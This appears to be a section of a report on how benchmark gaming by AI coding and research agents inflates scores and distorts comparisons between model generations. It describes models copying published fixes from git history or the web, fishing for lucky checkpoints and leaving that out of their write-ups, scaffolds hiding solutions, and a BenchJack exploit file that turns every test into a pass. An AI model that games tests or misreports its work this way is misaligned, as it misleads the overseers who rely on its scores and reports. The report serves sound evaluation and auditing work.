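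Some ratios measure how much faster people can reach the older model's result when they use the newer model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people worked with either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If gaming had inflated the Opus 4.6 group's result, and matching it had taken six hours, the speed-up would have been only 1.3 times. If nobody could match the inflated result honestly, the ratio could not be calculated.

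### Scores stated as a share of a known gain

Tests of AI research often express a model's result as a share of the improvement that people have already made:

share = (new result − baseline) / (reference result − baseline)

The baseline appears twice in this formula, so an error in it can have a large effect when the reference scores only slightly higher than the baseline. Suppose a predecessor truly scores 60, a human method scores 64 and a successor scores 62. The successor has achieved half the human method's gain. If gaming had raised the predecessor's recorded score to 63, the formula would give (62 − 63) / (64 − 63), or −100 per cent.

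Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* uses this kind of score. Agents had to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard. The baseline took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600, a gap of 690. Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, which closed 564 of those 690 steps, or 81.7 per cent of the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol closed 35.9 per cent and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1 per cent.

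A public leaderboard had accepted the same baseline at 3,250 steps, but the baseline needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's check. If Prime Intellect had used the leaderboard's figure while holding the agents to its own check, Fable 5's share would have fallen to 80.6 per cent, and GPT-5.5's from 8.1 to 2.5 per cent. An error of 40 steps can erase most of a small gain, though it makes little difference to a model that saves hundreds of steps.

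They were therefore right to test the baseline again under their own rule. But the human record came from a submission still awaiting acceptance. If it also needed 40 more steps to pass the stricter check, Fable 5's share would rise to 86.8 per cent. Fable 5's best run was also much longer than GPT-5.5's, at 8.7 days compared with 1.1. After 24 hours, Fable 5's run had closed about 41 per cent of the gap, still far more than GPT-5.5's.

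The group designed its check around tricks from earlier tests, in which models stopped runs early or exploited the number of samples to pass. Each record claim now requires eight training runs with settings that the agent can't change. An automatic monitor produced hundreds of reports without finding any cheating, which makes these results more trustworthy than scores from a test with an open loophole.

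*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder task that the research group Epoch AI set in October 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new way of training a language model further. The reference was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had internet access or had seen the paper that introduced the method.

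On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But it slowed training considerably, and at similar training times it achieved only 15 per cent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models' write-ups suggested more progress than Owen and Bye found. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described some of its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye consider this probable reward hacking, though they aren't sure how deliberate it was, and they excluded the resulting gains. They also found that both write-ups exaggerated how new the methods were.

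If Epoch AI had recorded the models' own claims, those claims would have become an inflated baseline for the next models. The best of several noisy runs scores higher on average than a single run, even when the method being tested does nothing. A fair comparison needs the same number of runs for both models, or a fresh run of each chosen method.

A successor's score on this test can also be inflated. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Sol, but its training data probably included the human paper, and it built its method from a partial copy of the one in the paper. So even if Sol's score were exactly right, part of Astra's gain would probably reflect memory rather than invention, which the test is supposed to measure.

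### How the choice of anchor changes a ranking

For open-ended questions, developers often report the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's answer to that of a fixed anchor model. Ranking models this way assumes that the judge's preferences are *transitive*, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20 models on AlpacaEval, whose usual anchor is GPT-4-Turbo. They examined four sets of three models. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences were non-transitive on 4.0 to 8.5 per cent of prompts, and the rate was highest for a set of three models of similar ability. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the rates were 21 to 23 per cent. Part of the cause was that the order of the answers influenced the judges.

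Averaging over all prompts removed the outright contradictions, but smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were tied at 50 per cent, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 68 per cent of the time, but it won 72 per cent. A difference of a few points is enough to change the ranking of models of similar ability, such as a successor and its closest rivals.

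The researchers then used each of the 20 models as the anchor in turn. Only 20 per cent of the models kept the same rank throughout, and on average two rankings agreed on 61 per cent of positions. The rankings may still be similar, because swapping four pairs of neighbours would be enough to move eight of the 20 models.

Comparing every model with every other gave a ranking closer to the one on LMArena, where people vote. The researchers measured the agreement with Kendall's correlation, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With an adjustment for the judge's preference for long answers, it rose from 0.821 to 0.863. A full tournament of 20 models requires 190 pairings instead of 19, but the researchers also developed a version that needs only about five to place a new model among 20 others.

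*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test. Twenty-two models answered 750 prompts from Arena-Hard-v2.0, and five judges made 866,250 comparisons of their answers. The researchers used each model in turn as the anchor and compared the resulting rankings with LMArena's.

Depending on the judge, Kendall's correlation with human rankings was 0.18 to 0.305 higher with the best anchor than with the worst. The largest difference was between 0.505 and 0.200, which means the best anchor put about 75 per cent of model pairs in the same order as people did and the worst about 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50. When every model was compared with every other, the correlation was 0.18 higher with the best judge than with the worst. Developers therefore have as much reason to choose the anchor carefully as the judge,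 though even the best anchors reached correlations of only 0.41 to 0.58.

Mid-strength models made the best anchors, and the strongest and weakest made the worst. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the worst anchor was o3, the strongest model. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts couldn't help rank the others. When an average pair of models was compared with o3, the two received different verdicts on only 45 per cent of prompts, compared with 61 per cent for o3 Mini, the best anchor on this measure.

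The choice of anchor also affects how many prompts a test needs. Detecting a small advantage, in which one model does better on 55 per cent of the prompts that separate the two, takes about 617 such prompts. To get that many, a test needs 1,372 prompts in total with o3 as the anchor and 1,012 with o3 Mini, but Arena-Hard-v2.0 has only 750. With o3, the ranking remained much worse than average however many of those 750 the researchers used.

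Whether a model is "middling" depends on which other models are in the comparison. A predecessor that was once a good anchor becomes a weak one as newer models improve, until most of them beat it on the same prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the anchor again for each group of models. They found that ten prompts are enough to identify the least useful candidate anchors. To learn only whether a successor beats its predecessor, evaluators should compare the two directly, but the result is weak evidence of how the successor compares with other models.

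### What a gamed anchor would add

Both studies tested the choice of anchor, not gaming by it. To estimate what gaming would add, suppose the anchor has learned a style of confident padding that the judge likes, and that this turns an even contest into a 70 per cent win. The usual statistical model for such contests, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each competitor a strength:

odds of beating the anchor = candidate's strength / anchor's strength

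The padding multiplies the strength of any model that uses it by 7/3. The win rates are then:

| Candidate | Against an honest anchor | Against a gamed anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Better model, honest | 70% | 50% |
| Weaker model, honest | 60% | 39% |
| Weaker model, same padding | 78% | 60% |

The gamed anchor hides the progress of both honest models. The better one appears only to equal its predecessor, and the weaker one appears to have fallen behind. However, the three candidates rank in the same order in both columns. The padded model comes first with either anchor because of its own gaming. Like the predecessor's inflation in the formula for reported gain, the anchor's inflation lowers every candidate's result without changing which one comes first. If the anchor is also the judge, or a close relative of the judge, preference leakage could add to the padded model's advantage.

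An anchor that games the evaluation on only some prompts can change the ranking of models that don't game it at all. Suppose half the prompts ask for writing and half for code. Against an anchor that doesn't game the evaluation, model P wins on 80 per cent of the writing prompts and 50 per cent of the code prompts, or 65 per cent overall. Model Q wins on 50 and 60 per cent, or 55 per cent overall. If the anchor instead wins every writing comparison by padding its answers, P's overall win rate falls to 25 per cent and Q's to 30. Q overtakes P because P's better writing no longer raises its score. The problem with o3 was a milder version of this, as its answers also left many prompts unable to separate the other models.

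Evaluators can look for such a trick by breaking down the win rates by type of prompt and repeating the comparison with a second anchor that has no known connection to the first. They can also have people read the anchor's answers, which are fixed and so need to be read only once (750 answers for Arena-Hard-v2.0). If they find gaming and replace the anchor, the old win rates can't be compared with the new ones. But if they kept the older models' answers, they can have the judge compare those with the new anchor's, without running the older models again.

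## How far gaming inflated published scores of coding agents

In audits of coding agents' published scores, evaluators closed the shortcuts and reran the tests. One leading model lost 14 points and a weaker model lost 31. An older version of the leading model lost less than one point, so inflation also differed between generations.

Most of this inflation comes from agents copying published fixes. SWE-bench and similar benchmarks use real bugs that programmers have already fixed publicly, so an agent with internet access can look up the fix. An agent without internet access may find it in the project's *git history*, a record of changes that comes with the code and sometimes includes changes made after the bug was reported. The copied fix passes the tests because it is correct, but the score then measures how well the agent searches instead of how well it programs.

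### Running the tests again without the answers

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes a 2026 audit by Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool. A model reviewed 731 runs in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, attempted SWE-Bench Pro, a difficult coding benchmark. The auditing model saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the run had passed. The audit found that in 63 per cent of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known fix. The fix came from the public web in 57 per cent of runs and from the git history in 9 per cent.

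Cursor then closed both routes and reran the benchmark. It removed the history before the agent started, restored it only for scoring, and blocked the internet except for sites that supply software packages. It did the same for several other models, including its own Composer 2.5.

Cursor has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a model that competes with the others it tested, and it recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. But on SWE-Bench Pro it reported a larger drop for its own model than for any other, which makes the finding more credible. Blocking the internet can also lower a score when there was no gaming, because the agent can no longer read documentation. The tiny loss for the older Opus 4.6 suggests that this effect is small, unless newer models rely more on documentation.

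Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code removed from a project, had a similar weakness because the removed code was still in the git history. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that groups similar agent actions and shows which groups one model uses far more than the others. The tool showed that MiniMax-M2.5 browsed the history and copied the original code far more than the other models did. The maintainers then removed the history and rescored the five affected models. MiniMax-M2.5's running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, so copying had made it look faster as well as more capable.

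Wang and colleagues report that IQuest-Coder-V1, an open coding model, got about a quarter of its correct answers on SWE-bench by copying fixes from the git history.

| Benchmark and model | How the gaming came to light | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 | A model read the run records | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Composer 2.5 | Sealed re-run | 74.7% | 54.0% |
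| Commit0, MiniMax-M2.5 | Comparison of actions across models | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| SWE-bench, IQuest-Coder-V1 | Commands in the run records | 81.4% | 76.2% |

### Copied answers that the models did not need

The share of copied answers is much larger than the drop in the score. Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63 per cent of its successful runs, or about 55 of its 87 points, but lost only 14 points when it could no longer do so. It apparently solved about three quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had retrieved without help the second time. Copied answers made up about 20 points of IQuest-Coder-V1's score, and it lost 5, almost the same proportion.

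*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct count. A leading model passed 351 tasks on which it had copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub, the website that hosts these projects. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them but failed the other 114, about 16 per cent of the benchmark's 731 tasks.

These agents therefore copied even when they were not stuck, contrary to what a simple model of gaming would assume. A weaker model is less able to solve tasks without copying. MiniMax-M2.5, for example, lost more than 60 per cent of its score when the history was removed.

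Opus 4.8's score was inflated by 55 points or by 14, depending on what the score is used for. The 14-point figure is the better estimate for comparing the model's ability with a successor's, because it accounts for what the model can do without the shortcut. The 55-point figure matters if a company wants to train a successor on the successful runs, because outcome filtering would keep all of them, with a contamination ratio of 63 per cent.

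### Inflation in older and newer models

Cursor also tested many models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a version with more programming languages. These are Jain's results for six of them at their highest listed effort settings:

| Model | Open test | Sealed test | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
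| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |

Between versions 4.6 and 4.8, Anthropic's model improved by 14.8 points on the open test but only 6.0 on the sealed test. About 60 per cent of the apparent progress therefore came from 4.8's open-test score being more inflated than 4.6's. Between 4.7 and 4.8, the model gained 6.4 points on the open test and 1.6 on the sealed test, and the sealed-test gain is small enough that chance might explain it.

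The ranking changed too. Opus 4.6 came last of the six models on the open test and third on the sealed one, while Composer 2.5 fell from third to last. A developer choosing between those two on the open scores would have picked a weaker model that gamed the test over a stronger one that did not.

The pattern doesn't hold for every company, since GPT-5.5's score was no more inflated than that of the older GPT-5.4. Effort also matters. Opus 4.8 lost 3.8 to 5.2 points at its three lower effort settings and more than 8 at the two highest, and Cursor saw more attempts at gaming when it told a model to keep working without stopping. Evaluators comparing two generations should therefore match both the effort setting and the instructions.

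Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, followed gaming over more generations in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026). They used language models to judge 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. They counted a run as gamed only with evidence of a specific shortcut, the agent's intention to use it, and its relevance to the grade. They then compared models from the same company on tasks those models had passed, and counted a task as gamed if any passing run on it was gamed.

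On the first version of SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.7 gamed 24 per cent of the tasks it passed, Claude Fable 5 gamed 73 per cent, and the later Fable 5.1 gamed 11 per cent. The share for OpenAI's models rose from 2 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 68 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Gaming may have inflated scores by less than these shares, because Cursor's results suggest that the models could have solved many of the tasks anyway.

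The fall may reflect differences in what the agents could access rather than greater honesty in the newest models. The evaluations did not all allow the same access to the internet and the git history, where agents can find fixes to copy. Most of the decline was in copying from the history, which fell from 84 cases to 1 between the two OpenAI models across the five benchmarks. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the trend as a description of these particular runs.

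In their figures, Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the matched tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had gamed 12 of those 13. Anyone who compared only the raw number of passes would have concluded that Fable 5.1 was less capable, when the drop was mainly due to less gaming.

### Tests that rejected correct work

Even the sealed scores are inaccurate, because SWE-Bench Pro also contained faulty tests. Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI had 23 engineers spend 404 hours reviewing the benchmark. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded another 89.

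Some faults made tasks too easy. In 34 tasks, for example, the tests missed part of the required change or checked incidental details. But many more faults could make correct work fail. In 141 tasks, the tests required something the instructions never mentioned. One task asked agents to list the applications installed on a Mac. Agents that followed the instructions reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample".

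Such repairs can have a large effect. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had not been solved by any model set-up before the repair, and all the leading systems could solve 15 of those 18 afterwards. Faulty tests had therefore lowered scores while leaked answers raised them. Opus 4.8's open score of 87.1 per cent may have been closer to its real ability than its sealed score of 73.0, but only because these two unrelated errors partly offset each other.

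Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 per cent of the 642 tasks remaining in the repaired version, with the answers sealed off. The difference between that score and Opus 4.8's 73.0 per cent does not measure progress between the two models, because the tasks also changed. Measuring progress would require running Opus 4.8 on the repaired version.

### Help from the surrounding software

An agent consists of a model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. Either can inflate a score. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, penalises the two differently. If a model exploits a loophole, for instance by finding a solution on the internet, the organisers set the reward for that attempt to zero. If the people who submit the agent alter the benchmark to their advantage or supply information about particular tasks, the organisers take down the whole entry.

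The organisers have published several cases:

- OpenBlock's agent OB-1 ran with altered time limits on the first version of the benchmark. OpenBlock said it had not known that this broke the rules, and resubmitted.
- OB-1 also contained encrypted solutions to the tasks. The organisers removed it, and OpenBlock apologised publicly.
- QuantFlow's agent Pilot uploaded each task's tests as part of its set-up. QuantFlow called this an accident. The organisers removed the entry and invited the company to resubmit.
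- ForgeCode's agent began each task by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several cases it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The organisers rescored those attempts to zero.

ForgeCode's case falls between the two categories because the scaffold called for the file, but the agent filled it with a solution. The distinction matters because a model's habit of looking up answers can pass to its successor, whereas solutions hidden in a scaffold only inflate the score the successor has to beat, unless someone trains the successor on those runs.

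Legitimate differences between scaffolds can also change scores. Dan and colleagues ran three open models with three scaffolds each. The choice of scaffold changed GLM-5.3's score by 0.9 points, Kimi K3's by 1.7 and Inkling's by 7.5. A company that changes both the model and the scaffold cannot attribute the whole gain to the model.

### Loopholes that nobody may have used

Wang and colleagues built a tool called BenchJack to find loopholes before an evaluation begins. It directs a coding agent to work out how a benchmark calculates scores, search for eight kinds of flaw, and write a program that exploits them. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during the real test.

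BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. On SWE-bench Verified, it needed only a nine-line file that changes every result to a pass and is loaded automatically by the program that runs the tests. Restoring the original test files, which blocked o4-mini's attempts to edit them, does not stop this exploit because it adds a new file.

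These results show how much gaming the benchmarks allowed, not how much occurred. The researchers deliberately wrote exploits, whereas a model in an ordinary evaluation is working through its tasks. When agents gamed the benchmarks in the audits above, they mostly used the much simpler method of looking up the published fix. A near-perfect score from BenchJack is therefore a good reason to check the run records behind published scores, but not to lower those scores.

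The tool can also help repair benchmarks. On four benchmarks without fundamental design flaws, repeated rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100 per cent to less than 10 per cent.

### How METR counts gamed runs

METR reports a model's ability as a *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. To estimate it, METR fits a curve to the model's results, which can be written as

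chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where *t* is the human expert's time, *h* is the horizon and *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR normally runs each task six times. Staff, language models and keyword searches flag runs that may have been gamed, then several people review the flagged runs and decide their scores. Its standard rule is to count a gamed run as a failure.

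For GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, the rule made an enormous difference:

| Treatment of gamed runs | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measure of the model's ability. Leaving out the gamed runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting those runs as successes put the estimate far beyond the range that METR trusts its tasks to measure. Other benchmark results led METR to believe the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so the highest figure is probably the least realistic.

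The estimate is so sensitive because the test contains few very long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. Suppose a model solves 90 per cent of one-hour tasks, and there are five 16-hour tasks. Fitting the curve to those two success rates gives:

| 16-hour tasks counted as solved | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 10 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 30 hours |
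| 4 of 5 | About 1,800 hours |

METR's real estimate uses many more tasks and changes less abruptly, but it depends on the long tasks in the same way. Deciding how to treat two gamed tasks can change the horizon from hours to months.

The choice of rule also changes how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with other models. Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat behind it under the strictest rule and far ahead under the most generous. A later model that reached 50 hours would have more than four times GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon under the strictest rule, but less than a fifth of it under the most generous.

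The rate of gaming also varies between sets of tasks. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier METR finding that OpenAI's o3 gamed 30.4 per cent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but only 0.7 per cent on HCAST, another set, possibly because models could see the scoring function in RE-Bench. METR uses tasks from both sets to estimate time horizons, so evaluators cannot apply one average correction for gaming to every task.

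### Correcting the old scores

Evaluators can first have a model check the existing run records for gaming, which takes much less compute than rerunning the tasks. But they need to know how often the check is wrong. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of legitimate passes, a model that solved 80 of 100 tasks without gaming would have its score lowered to 76. That four-point error is larger than many gaps between leading models.

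Luo and colleagues tested their auditor against two of the researchers, who independently labelled 39 runs. The two agreed on 31, and the auditor gave the same answer on all 31. This is encouraging, but 31 runs are too few to rule out an error rate of about 9 per cent. The comparison also excludes the eight runs on which the researchers disagreed, which were probably the hardest. Jain gives no error rate for Cursor's auditor, so the drop in the sealed test is stronger evidence than the 63 per cent figure.

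An auditor that checks for gaming can flag innocent behaviour. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, includes instructions for such an auditor. The most common mistake is to treat any look at the git history as gaming. Reading changes made before the bug report is normal debugging, but reading the later fix reveals the answer. Terminal-Bench lets submitters challenge its auditor's findings, which reduces the risk of unfair penalties, and its organisers plan to publish the auditor so that developers can check their own runs first.

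A sealed re-run measures ability more reliably if the seal works. Removing the git history and blocking the internet closes the main routes for gaming, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* does both. Agents may still find other ways to pass. When Dan and colleagues blocked the internet, some agents forged a software component they could not download. Their solutions passed on the computer where the agent had worked. The researchers detected these false passes only by applying the submitted code changes alone to a clean copy of the project, where the solutions failed.

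Repeating the known exploit isn't enough to test whether a fix works. In one task, Luo and colleagues blocked the command that had revealed the answer, and the command then failed. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts read it. After they removed that copy, new attempts produced an honest pass and none reached the hidden test. They also checked that agents could still solve the repaired tasks. In a task about reconstructing a robot, three models had looked up the answer online. With the internet blocked, only one of their nine new attempts succeeded.

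The developer Poolside found that all four agent benchmarks in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) were open to gaming through git history or web searches. It removed the leaked history, ran its models on the repaired versions, and found no significant gaming when it audited the runs. That makes Poolside's scores more trustworthy, but a fair comparison with an older model also requires running that model on the repaired versions, which is possible only while the model is still available.

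Version numbers help readers avoid mixing incompatible scores. METR labels its time horizons 1.0 or 1.1 depending on the set of tasks used, and Dan and colleagues advise maintainers to number each version of a benchmark and release all the grades. When organisers remove an entry or change a score, they should say why and give the old and new figures. Otherwise, a company that copied the old score into a chart may keep using it as the baseline for new models.

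Sealing a benchmark does not remove answers that a model has memorised. The fixes for SWE-Bench Pro were public before developers trained the models that Dan and colleagues tested.

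## What happens over several generations

Developers repeatedly use one model to help build the next, so a habit can pass through several generations. It may grow or fade, depending largely on whether each round of training rewards it.

### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

The goblin case mentioned at the start is the best-documented example of a wrongly rewarded habit spreading. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the full history.

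After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

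Mentions of the creatures rose again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced most of them to the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting that instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic about science. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as other answers.

The instruction to be playful explained only part of this. OpenAI compared answers the model gave to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher.

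That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instruction. Yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without the instruction. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward made the model mention goblins more often, and fine-tuning on the model's own outputs then strengthened the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

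OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4.

As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, or any other animals or creatures, unless they are clearly relevant to the request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which applies when the model runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that the instruction appeared twice in a prompt that OpenAI made public before explaining the problem. Such an instruction suppresses a habit without removing it from the model, so if GPT-5.5 wrote training examples without the instruction, it could pass the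 habit on to models trained on them.

The case shows that a small error in one reward can spread well beyond the setting the reward was meant for and appear in later models. Timing also mattered, because the next model's training began during the roughly four months between the first measurement and the fix.

OpenAI doesn't say how much of the goblin habit's spread came from reusing outputs. GPT-5.5 may have learned it from old examples, from the faulty reward, or from both. The habit was also harmless and easy to see, since anyone could notice a mention of goblins and a keyword search could count them, whereas a coding shortcut can look like ordinary work. No evaluation baseline is known to have been corrupted.

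### A full chain that nobody has documented

Gaming causes a wrong development decision in the way this report describes only if it goes unnoticed, it inflates the score that a later model must beat, and the developer then keeps the wrong model or training method. None of the cases and experiments described so far documents all three steps.

Several sources document a model gaming a benchmark and its inflated score being accepted. MiniMax-M2.5's inflated score on Commit0, for example, stood until the benchmark's maintainers investigated it. But no developer has reported rejecting a better model because it fell short of that score.

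This absence is weak evidence that such mistakes are rare. Companies seldom publish the models they discard. To discover the mistake, a company would have to audit the old score and retest the discarded model, which it has little reason to do once it has moved on. Until someone does this, the full chain remains a plausible inference from its parts.

### When gaming grows and when it fades

A simple model helps to explain what could happen over several rounds. It is an illustration, not a fit to data. Suppose each round of training multiplies the *odds* of gaming by a fixed number *k*, where

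odds = share of attempts that game / share that do not

odds after *n* rounds = starting odds × kⁿ

Odds are more convenient than percentages here because repeated multiplication can never push the share above 100 per cent. Starting from 1.2 per cent, the share of cheats in the puzzle experiment's training data, the results are:

| Rounds | Gaming if k = 3 | Gaming if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
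| 1 | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 9.9% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 24.7% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 74.7% | 0.04% |

Selection on the proxy score raises *k*. Keeping only the runs that pass multiplies the odds of a shortcut by

pass rate of runs with the shortcut / pass rate of runs without it

Given the Qwen Team's pass rates for coding runs, the filter alone would give a *k* of about 1.2 for retrieving the solution and about 0.8 for tampering with the tests, so tampering would slowly fade unless something else encouraged it.

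Reinforcement learning can increase cheating far more than fine-tuning alone. In the puzzle experiment, fine-tuning multiplied Qwen3-8B's odds of cheating by about four, but fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning multiplied them by roughly 2,000. So *k* is not constant in practice, and a single round of reinforcement learning with an open loophole can do more damage than many rounds of copying.

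Checking the true score lowers *k*. An audit that removes nine in ten gamed examples divides their odds in the training data by ten, which lowers *k* from 3 to 0.3. Fresh human data lowers *k* by diluting the gamed examples. Adding one honest example for every existing one roughly halves the odds, so *k* falls only from 3 to 1.5 and the gaming still grows. Bringing *k* below 1 takes more than two honest examples for every existing one, assuming the effect depends on the proportion of gamed examples.

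### Habits that no score selects

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained chains of models on their predecessors' outputs. They gave the first model in each chain one of seven traits, such as flattery, misanthropy or superstitious optimism, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the trait's strength from 1 to 100. A trait counted as amplified if it gained at least 15 points in the fourth round or later.

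Most traits held steady or faded. When the models learned from documents their predecessors had written, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Where a trait did grow, a small change in the setup could prevent it. In one chat experiment, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples, but when it had learned from 26, the trait had almost vanished by the sixth round. Growth also tended to ruin the writing, and one model that reached nearly maximum optimism mostly produced strings of lucky emojis.

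Traits grew much more reliably when Roe and colleagues trained each model to prefer the latest model's answers to the original model's. This selects for the trait, because the trait distinguishes the two sets of answers. But growth also depended on continuing to train the same model from round to round. When every round restarted from the original model, the trait mostly did not grow, and in the one configuration where it did, the growth stopped after the second round.

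Hidden traits can also survive for many generations without selection. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls through ten generations of models using only number sequences, a form of transfer called subliminal learning. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained on its predecessor's numbers.

When asked to choose an animal, the first teacher mentioned owls every time. Its students did so 55.6 per cent of the time, and the tenth generation did so 21.1 per cent of the time. After the first step, *k* is about 0.84 per round. The figures come from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because the teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so the preference could fade faster in other chains. Ten generations are also too few to tell whether it would eventually disappear.

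The tenth-generation models never mentioned owls when the researchers removed the standard instruction used in their training, but their internal activity still showed a shift like the one in the original teachers. The researchers measured how each tenth-generation model's activity differed from the base model's and added that difference to an untrained copy. The copy then mentioned owls in 18.9 per cent of its answers, even without the instruction. If gaming behaves the same way, a test under one set of instructions could miss a habit that appears under another.

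Neither study included a test that the trait could help a model pass. Because nothing rewarded the trait, a *k* near or below 1 is unsurprising. Cheating that passes a test has an advantage in every round that uses the same test, so these results are only partly reassuring about gaming.

### Models that write their own answer key

In other experiments, each round's model supplies the answers used to train the next. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, started with two copies of one base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. Each round had three steps:

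1. The Challenger trained to write questions on which the Solver's answers agreed about half the time.
2. The Solver answered each new question ten times, and its most common answer became the label. The researchers kept questions on which three to seven of the ten answers matched it.
3. The Solver trained on these questions and earned a reward whenever it matched the label.

No human labels entered the process, so the Solver's mistakes could become the next round's answer key. In the main analysis, which treated GPT-4o's answers as the truth, 79 per cent of the labels were correct in the first round, 69 per cent in the second and 63 per cent in the third. A separate analysis of a 4-billion-parameter model used Gemini to check the labels and continued for a fourth round:

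| Round | Correct labels | Average score on mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 |

The model's performance improved for three rounds while its labels got worse, and then it declined. Rising scores therefore did not prove that the training data was still sound.

Label accuracy fell partly because the questions became harder, not only because errors accumulated. The first-round Solver got 59 per cent of the first round's questions right and 47 per cent of the third's. Wrong labels also don't fully explain the models' later decline. A model with 0.6 billion parameters started to get worse when 70.6 per cent of its labels were correct, while the larger model was still improving at 48.8 per cent. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models also lost variety or amplified their own biases.

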